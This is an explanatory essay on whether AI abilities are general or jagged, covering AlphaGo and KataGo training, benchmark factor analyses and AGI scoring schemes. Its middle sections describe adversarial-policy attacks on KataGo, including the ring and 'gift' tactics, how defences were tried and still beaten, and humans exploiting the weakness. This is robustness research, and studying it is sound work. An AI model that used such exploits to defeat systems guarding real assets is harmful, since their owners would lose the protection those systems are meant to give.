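Grace expects general AI to take some time to cross the human range too. If it consists of many narrow skills that improve gradually and at different times, its overall performance shouldn't improve much faster than the skills do. But she gives reasons why it might. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, while she very roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. An AI that worked more like a brain might therefore cross the human range faster.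 Her estimate treats a doubling as about seven standard deviations of brain size. Brain size has a correlation of about one third with intelligence, so the doubling would add about two standard deviations of intelligence, which she converts to 300 points using a borrowed figure. Grace calls the correlations problematic, and extrapolating from differences between ordinary people to a brain twice the normal size is a big leap.

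A bigger problem, raised in a reader's comment under Grace's post, is that chess champions differ from beginners mostly in how much they have trained. A wide range of chess ratings therefore shows that training makes a big difference at chess, and the range could be just as wide if people hardly differed in general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Bostrom could accept every figure above and still hold their view. A better test of it would compare people with equal training, whose ratings probably span a much narrower range.

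This objection matters less for predicting when AI will be able to do skilled work, because there it must match highly trained people. Even if the human range is narrow, AI will cross it quickly only if progress is fast relative to its width. Chess and Go are evidence against the assumption that programs always cross the range of trained human skill quickly, but we can infer little from them about the range of general intelligence.

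### How AlphaGo and its successors learned

Deep Blue searched through enormous numbers of possible continuations and judged them by criteria that its engineers had largely written themselves. This works badly in Go, where there are far more possible moves and it is hard to write down what makes a position good. AlphaGo learned to judge positions instead, and an expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) called it the first clear hybrid of deep learning and search. DeepMind built it in four steps:

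1. It trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. Given a position, this "policy network" predicted which move a strong player would make.
2. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely.
3. DeepMind used games from this self-play to train a "value network", which estimated who would win from a given position.
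4. During a real game, a search looked ahead through possible continuations. The policy network suggested which moves to explore, and the value network and quick simulated games judged where they led.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. DeepMind gave it only the rules, and it started by playing random moves. A single network both suggested moves and predicted the winner. Before each move, a search used the network to look ahead, and the move it chose was usually better than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from. This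 cycle repeated over millions of games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) collects the ratings DeepMind published for its AlphaGo programs. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, the one that beat Lee Sedol 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero about 4,500 after three days of training. AlphaGo Zero's lead of about 760 points over the Lee Sedol version predicts a score of 99% against it, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of their games.

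AlphaZero applied much the same procedure to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo rating points. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, after four hours of training.

These four hours exclude the decades researchers needed to prepare the learning method, the code and the roughly 5,000 specialised chips that generated games, so they are not comparable to the 49 years computer chess took to cross the human range. The length of a training run also depends on how many chips work at once. An early version of KataGo, an open-source program that learns in a similar way, needed the equivalent of 513 days of training on one graphics chip to beat the leading open Go programs. 513 chips would do this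 in about a day if they could share the work perfectly. KataGo's current public run started in November 2020 and was still going in September 2026, after more than 106 million training games.

Training times do matter for the level claim in another way, because they suggest that once a method is known, a new system can get from below human level to above it in days. The time between AGI and superintelligence could be short if developers can fix a general AI's last weaknesses with methods they already have. If each weakness needs a new idea, the decades that chess and Go took are a better guide than training times.

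AlphaZero's learning method was general, at least among games of this kind, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go. KataGo is slightly broader because one network handles many board sizes and rule variants, but it plays only Go. AlphaZero's engineers could retrain it for a new game with much less work than reprogramming Deep Blue would take, but for an unrelated task they would still need a simulator and a way of keeping score.

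### Weak players who beat a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Much of the skill is therefore in seeing which groups are in danger.

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether a program that was far better than people on average could still have serious weaknesses. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be especially hard to exploit, since it was the strongest publicly available Go program and learning from games against an opponent should expose weaknesses. They measured the amount of search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo considers before each move. By their estimate, it was better than any person when it used more than 128 visits, and at 512 it was more than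 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would play, but it had no access to the network's weights.

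The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic and trained a second adversary. This one lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until just before it loses the ring, often until the last move. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, it lost 97% of 1,000 games this way.

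More search helped but didn't solve the problem. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also picked five positions in which KataGo could still have avoided losing. Given a billion visits for each, it chose a losing move in all five.

Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, the adversary ranked at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice, and a member of the team who had barely played Go beat it. So novices beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, and no set of Elo ratings can describe all three results.

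People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 against a KataGo program on the same server, without help from a computer. He won again after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. According to a post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a much weaker amateur, ranked 5 kyu, also reported succeeding.

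### How well the defences worked

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began running a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched very little. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

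Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to find a new attack and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas, so it might have trouble with a large ring.

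| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
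| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was a new type, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to take back what it needs. In every other row the attacker used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that the differences between these versions are subtle to people and barely affect how hard they are to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

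The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. But every defended program was still easier to trick than a person, and human players could carry out several of the new attacks. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against itself may never be punished for mistakes that its opponent also makes. KataGo's move to transformers in August 2026 therefore doesn't guarantee that the weakness has gone.

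ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program of this type, also had an elementary gap. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that it often mishandled ladders, a zigzag chase across the board that beginners learn early.

### What "superhuman" means here

KataGo's rating is an average over games against opponents who mostly try to play well, and it is very high because they almost never build the one kind of position that KataGo misreads. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited the weakness before a program found it. So a system can be far better than people on average and still make an error that no strong human would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this of strange intelligence, and here it occurs within a single narrow skill.

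The test was arguably unfair to KataGo. Nobody has ever played a million practice games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and an opponent who did might well find some absurd weakness. The copy of KataGo also couldn't learn during the experiment, whereas a person would notice after the first few losses and change tactics. But that ability to adapt is a real advantage people have over a fixed program. And the ring attack isn't obscure once someone has pointed it out, since novices can learn to defend against it in a few minutes.

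Even ordinary play can make the gap look smaller than the ratings suggest. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even six stones might be needed. Shin had studied KataGo for months, and in the final game he concentrated on securing territory and avoided aggressive fights. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, reportedly enough to weigh 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms, and three games are too few to measure the gap. Still, a program can win nearly every game played without a handicap without playing much better on each move, because small advantages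 add up over a long game.

### From games to open-ended work

AI can reach superhuman skill unusually easily in games, because the rules are fixed, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and every game ends with a clear result. The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games. No one can run a company or treat a patient that many times to see what works, so progress in such fields could be slower than in Go, even with the same learning method. It could also be faster, because language models learn from what people have already written and don't have to discover everything by trial and error.

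Games are also a poor guide to which human skills are hard for machines. Chess looked like a test of high intelligence because people find it difficult, but Yann LeCun and colleagues have argued that people may simply not be very good at it. When a program beats everyone at chess, we learn almost nothing about whether it could plan a holiday.

Tseng and colleagues see Go as a case where it should be easy to build a program without serious blind spots, because the program is far better than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. If researchers can't do it in Go, they argue, it will be harder in the open-ended world. This worry is reasonable but limited in two ways. If self-play causes the weakness, systems that learn in other ways may have different weaknesses, or fewer. And an opponent had to steer KataGo into the bad positions on purpose. Such deliberate attacks may be rare for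 an AI that designs bridges, but an AI that guards a bank's computers will face them all the time.

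## Whether language models have one general ability or several

Go programs have only one skill, so their history can't show whether different abilities improve together. Language models offer better evidence because hundreds of them have taken the same tests. If one underlying ability drives all their scores, whatever makes a model better at mathematics should also improve its weak areas, and uneven performance would be less likely to last. If the abilities are separate, developers have to work on each one, and any they neglect could stay far below the human level for years.

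Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on other, seemingly unrelated tests. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says it usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation among people. Finding such a factor doesn't show whether its cause is one mental capacity, such as processing speed, or many small abilities that different tests draw on in overlapping combinations.

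### How to find a general factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The table shows the correlations between three of these tests: choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, solving arithmetic word problems, and answering questions about passages on European history. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

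| | Common sense | Arithmetic | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Arithmetic | 0.58 | 1 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1 |

Principal component analysis looks for a single number per model that summarises as much of this as possible:

1. Rescale each test so that the average score is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3.
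2. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Here the weights are 0.580 for common sense, 0.546 for arithmetic and 0.605 for history.
3. Work out the variance of this sum from the weights and the correlations, and divide it by the total.

$$0.580^2 + 0.546^2 + 0.605^2 + 2\,(0.580 \times 0.546 \times 0.58 + 0.580 \times 0.605 \times 0.79 + 0.546 \times 0.605 \times 0.68) \approx 2.37$$

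The first component therefore accounts for 2.37/3, or 79%, of the variance. The other two components, uncorrelated with the first and with each other, account for 15% and 6%.

The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. With three unrelated tests, each component would have accounted for 33%. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.47, which is about average for people, the first component would account for 65% of the variance with three tests, 60% with four and 51% with twelve. A high share from only a few tests is therefore weaker evidence of one general ability than the same share from many tests.

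Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variance that tests have in common from the variance specific to each test. Some studies report the general factor's share of all the variance, and others report its share of only the common variance, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable.

### Results from large samples

All the tests in Ilić and Gignac's data correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. They expected four narrower abilities beneath it (reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge), but a statistical model with those four didn't fit the data. They found only one narrower ability, which combined reading and knowledge.

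Part of the difference from people is due to measurement. Random errors weaken correlations, and a long test taken by a machine that doesn't get tired has fewer of them. Half of the tests had 300 questions or more. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather alike, since none measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. But human scores on verbal tests correlate with each other at only about 0.55 to 0.60, so similarity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

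Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and practised skill. They also point out that "general" means something different in psychology than it usually does in "AGI". Psychologists use it to describe how abilities correlate, at any level of performance, so a group of models could have a very strong general factor even if every one was far below the human level.

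Two analyses from 2026 found even higher shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report that a single factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI). Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, and found that the first component explains 79%. Zhu's sample has 96 entries but fewer models, because some entries are the same model at different reasoning settings. Both studies took their scores from the firm Artificial Analysis, so they don't confirm each other independently.

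Zhu also tried to predict scores on each work-like benchmark from scores on the other eleven. The average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the missing one, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the methods that predicted best, but did worse than the average with another family of methods. The scores seem to reflect something beyond a single general ability, but it adds little to the predictions.

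*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, finds that the first component accounts for a smaller share of the variance, about half, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied and include video questions and computer games. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, is high for models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest.

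Epoch AI separately compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories, although Epoch AI's method notes swap these two figures.

### Did reasoning models weaken the factor?

Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, arrived in September 2024. Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since developers stopped relying only on bigger networks and more text. He divides the models into periods and analyses each period separately, using the same four benchmarks for general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

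| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer warns that the last period has only four models, too few for a statistical test. As a check, he shuffled the scores on each benchmark at random, which destroys any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models, the first component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and with four models this would happen more often. So the 64% is weak evidence that the last period even had a general factor, let alone that the factor had shrunk.

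The earlier fall has somewhat better support. On a set of five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. Both shares are too high to be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the fall is real. In Zhu's data from July 2026, nearly two years after reasoning models arrived, the first component is still 79% on a wider set of tests. The factor may have weakened, but it hasn't disappeared.

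Krakauer also argues that beneath the general factor, models become better at one kind of task at the expense of another. When he subtracts the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. But if five tests contribute about equally to a component, each model's remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a positive remainder on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. This alone gives an average correlation of roughly −0.25. The positive correlations that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics is still correlated with PhD-level science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

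### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the remaining weaknesses should shrink without special effort in the deep world and would need targeted work in the contingent one.

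Some of the correlation comes from differences in the models' ages. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, so a sample that contains both will show high correlations even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Krakauer corrected for this by measuring how far each model's scores were above or below the trend for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the correction reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In a similar analysis by Zhu, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 75% to 60%, but the uncertainty range included no fall at all. A dominant factor remains after the correction, though it is probably weaker than it appears in the raw figures.

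Whether to make this correction depends on the question. The correction helps show whether a common mechanism links the abilities of models of the same age. But the trend over time contains real progress, as Zhu notes, and it is direct evidence that the tested abilities have improved together, whatever the reason.

Model size raises a similar problem. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 19 language and reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. He regards this factor as a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a network. Controlling for size reduced the average rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people. Even before this adjustment, his data supported five factors rather than one. However, size could be a cause of general ability. Bigger networks being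 better at nearly everything is much what one would expect in the deep world.

Training data could also produce a general factor. Developers differ in how much text they use and how well they filter it. A model trained on more and better text will know more history and more chemistry, so it will score higher on both without any single ability having improved. Krakauer points out that models learn from much the same internet text, but text that every model has seen can't create correlations on its own, because correlations depend on differences between models.

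Developers can also train models for the benchmarks they know the public will look at, and sometimes the test questions themselves end up in the training data. Because a rich company can prepare its models for every well-known benchmark and a small one can't, the scores would have a strong general factor that partly reflected developers' budgets.

Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which may be stronger evidence, since they would need it less if general improvement were enough. But training on one industry's tasks might also help with others, so the spending isn't conclusive. Epoch AI expects broad improvement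 to continue in either world for as long as companies can afford the data and computing power. In the contingent world, weaknesses that nobody has much reason to pay to fix are the most likely to last.

### Tests that are missing

These studies can only analyse tests on which models' scores differ. If every model scores zero, or every model gets full marks, the test has no variance and contributes nothing to the general factor. The method therefore cannot detect abilities that all models lack, although these matter most for whether a jagged profile will last.

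Tests that are easy for people and hard for models are also scarce in the standard collections. Ilić and Gignac had no spatial tests available, and Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. There may be some bias in the other direction, since Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them.

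Haznitrama and colleagues tried to fill the gap by giving ten models three tests from neuropsychology: Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing figure in a grid of patterns; a search for tokens hidden in boxes; and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the standard benchmarks, as expected if there is a general factor. But the image version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. The estimate is very rough because so few models were tested, but it suggests that adding more tests of this kind could considerably reduce the general factor's share. Among the six models with results for both, scores on the image version did correlate with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles.

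### A strong factor and an inhuman profile

Suppose the general factor turned out to be as strong as it could possibly be. Models could still have abilities quite unlike a person's. In this made-up example, a typical person scores 100 on each test:

| | Facts | Coding | Image puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 120 | 80 | 10 |
| Model B | 150 | 110 | 20 |
| Model C | 180 | 140 | 30 |

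Among the three models, every correlation is exactly 1 and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. All three score above people on facts and far below them on image puzzles, but the analysis doesn't show this because it starts by subtracting the models' average on each test and doesn't use the human scores. Adding 1,000 points to every model's puzzle score would leave the result unchanged.

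A perfect general factor also doesn't mean that abilities reach the human level at the same time. In the earlier example of an AI whose four abilities all doubled every year, the four scores would be perfectly correlated over time, but learning reached the human level years after recall passed it. A strong factor is a reason to expect weak abilities to keep rising, but it doesn't guarantee that they will reach the human level soon.

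This partly answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry about how to weight different abilities. When scores correlate this closely, most reasonable weightings will rank the models in roughly the same order, so it makes sense to call one model more capable than another overall. The weights still matter when comparing a model with a person, because a person has different strengths.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave their tests to small groups of people. People found Raven's matrices much easier as pictures than as text, while the models did better with text. In the token search, people mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had a full record of their moves, but several still scored near zero on the hard image version.

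For eight of the ten models, the order of difficulty of the tests' parts was either unrelated to the human order or tended to reverse it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, matched the human order about as well as people matched each other. If later models also match it, that will count against the profile claim. But the comparison covers only the order of difficulty within three tests, so a model could match the human order perfectly and still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

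## Language models scored against human abilities

Factor analyses compare models with one another, so they can't show how a model's abilities differ from a person's. That comparison requires scoring people and models on the same abilities. Researchers have been trying to do this since late 2025, and their main difficulties have been deciding which abilities to count and finding people to compare with the models.

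### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, ten to twenty broad abilities beneath it, and many narrow abilities below those. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals are now based on it, explicitly or implicitly.

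The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues divide these into narrower ones and give example tasks, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. An assessor uses the best tests available at the time to judge whether the AI can do the tasks, so two assessors could arrive at different totals. A score of 100 means the AI has mastered everything on the list, which is more than most people with a degree could manage.

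| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and changing information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval (recalling facts fluently, without inventing any) | 4 | 4 |
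| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most striking result. The tasks include recalling the name of someone the AI met the day before, applying a formatting standard that a colleague explained earlier in the week, and summarising the end of a draft novel it read the previous day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' condition to amnesia, because a model has to relearn the context in every new conversation.

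Developers get round this by giving the model a lot of text at once, such as all the code for a program. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that this one is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that people who mistake it for real memory will misjudge when AGI will arrive. They make a similar complaint about using internet search to stop models from making up facts.

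When their paper came out in October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026 their website for the definition still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

The AGI score does support the profile claim for GPT-5, which gets full marks in mathematics and zero for remembering what happened the day before, a combination no healthy adult would have. The score is less useful for the order claim, because each ability is capped at 10 points. GPT-5 would get 10 for mathematics whether it was slightly or vastly better than an educated adult. It also gets only one point for reading speed, although it reads much faster than anyone alive. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AI is far smarter than people on some specific tasks. They also list several kinds of AI that could arrive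 before or after AGI, including one that can produce a pandemic pathogen and one that can do all of AI research without people, but the AGI score would not show that either had arrived.

### Three ways to add up the same scores

The 57% is an arithmetic mean, so full marks in mathematics make up for having no memory of yesterday. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on one another and that the weakest can limit what the whole system does. He proposes scoring the same profile with a family of means:

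$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When $p = 1$, the result is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

The table applies these to the scores above, as percentages of full marks. The last column shows GPT-5 with a hypothetical 3 out of 10 for long-term memory storage and its other scores unchanged. Fourati also tries this change.

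| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with some memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 30 |

AI got more than halfway to AGI in two years if progress is measured by the arithmetic mean, and adding a little memory would barely change that score. The other two means show no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they would rise enormously with a little memory.

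Fourati starts from a total of 58, one point higher than the figure above, and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 instead of 0. The difference arises mainly because he replaces each zero score with a millionth of full marks, since a single zero would make the whole mean 0. Using a billionth would give about 8, and a hundredth about 39. Nobody could measure whether GPT-5's memory storage is a millionth or a billionth of a person's, so the 16 has no real meaning.

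Fourati's preferred measure averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Half of that range has the same problem with zeros. He points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support for the measure, because slightly easier puzzles would have raised those results without changing GPT-5's abilities.

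Nearly all the difference between the two means comes from long-term memory storage. When that ability is excluded, GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 63 and its geometric mean is 58. How much the deficit matters depends on what the score is used to judge. People with severe amnesia can often reason and talk normally, and it would be absurd to say they had no general intelligence. But most of them couldn't do a job that depends on remembering last week, and for such a job 57% looks much too high. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that an AI with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still be functionally impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

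### Whether a theory of human differences suits machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on how people differ, so it covers little of what nearly everyone can do. For example, intelligence tests don't need to check whether someone can spend an afternoon on a task without forgetting its purpose, because almost any adult can. An AI could in principle get full marks on every ability in the theory and still be unable to do this. Factor analyses of models have the reverse problem, because they miss any ability that all the models lack.

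The ADeLe Team, researchers with their own method of evaluating AI, argue more broadly against borrowing factor analysis from psychology. They say factor analysis needs a stable population and a very diverse set of tests. The structure of human abilities hardly changes from one decade to the next, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover human intelligence reasonably well, and machines may need different tests, just as children and adults do.

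The point about stability applies better to the studies that look for factors in models' scores than to Hendrycks and colleagues, who use the human results only as a checklist. Their approach depends on whether the checklist is a good one for AI, and the choice of items has a large effect on the total. GPT-5 gets 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the remaining 70, or 40%. The same model would have scored much lower under a theory that gave less weight to what people learn at school.

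The ADeLe method also starts from a list of abilities, 18 in this case. For each ability, experts wrote a scale that rates how much of it a problem demands. The team uses a model's results on rated problems to estimate how high a demand it can handle on each scale, and then predicts whether it will solve new problems. They tried this on 15 models, the most advanced being OpenAI's o1. They tested the predictions on types of task that hadn't been used to make them. When a problem the model solved was compared with one it failed, the solved problem had the higher predicted chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

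According to the ADeLe Team, the starting list of abilities doesn't matter much, as long as somebody checks which abilities predict results. If that is right, the human origin of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory isn't a serious objection in itself. A better objection is that nobody knows what a working memory score of 4 implies about the tasks an AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their own score doesn't directly predict automation.

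The ADeLe Team also think the claim that language models have only one to three underlying abilities is inconsistent with the claim that their abilities are jagged. This seems mistaken, because models that differ from each other along only one dimension can still all differ from people in the same way.

### People and models on four scales

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a well-educated adult, but their published scores don't include a group of adults who took the same tests. A statistical analysis from August 2026 uses human results, treating groups of people as extra test-takers and fitting them alongside AI models to scores from a wide range of benchmarks.

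An earlier version put everyone on a single scale, similar to an index on which Epoch AI rates models. That works badly once people are included. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on PhD-level science questions, and for many models it is the other way round. No single ranking can produce both results, so the new version gives each test-taker four abilities. The expected score of test-taker $i$ on benchmark $b$ is

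$$c_b + (1 - c_b)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{ik} - d_b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the test-taker's level of ability $k$ and $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark draws on that ability. The benchmark's difficulty is $d_b$, and $c_b$ is the score that guessing would earn, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the actual scores scatter around the expected ones.

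Suppose a puzzle benchmark draws only on the first ability and a science exam only on the second, each with a weight of 2, a difficulty of 0 and no credit for guessing. A person with a level of 1 in the first ability and −1 in the second would have expected scores of 88% on the puzzles and 12% on the exam. A model with the levels reversed would have expected scores of 12% and 88%.

The formula adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one, as in an arithmetic mean. The analysts also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculations did not converge. There may have been too little data, so this failure doesn't show that Fourati is wrong that weak abilities hold back strong ones.

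The nine human groups are average people, "skilled generalists" (such as scientists answering questions outside their own subject), experts in the relevant field, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. The analysts named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projected to pass |
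|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and similar visual puzzles | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard questions in biology, chemistry and mathematics | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | About level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
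| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly easy tests | Unknown, as no leading model has taken the main tests | No projection |

On this evidence, the best models of 2026 don't have a human profile, since they are ahead of every group of people on one ability and behind experts on another. It is less clear whether the science result also supports the order claim. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and people with PhDs in the subject scored 43%, which the analysts take mainly as a sign of how much the questions depend on breadth of recall. All the models in the analysis since 2023 are above the human groups on the science ability, yet the models of 2023 were certainly not better scientists than people.

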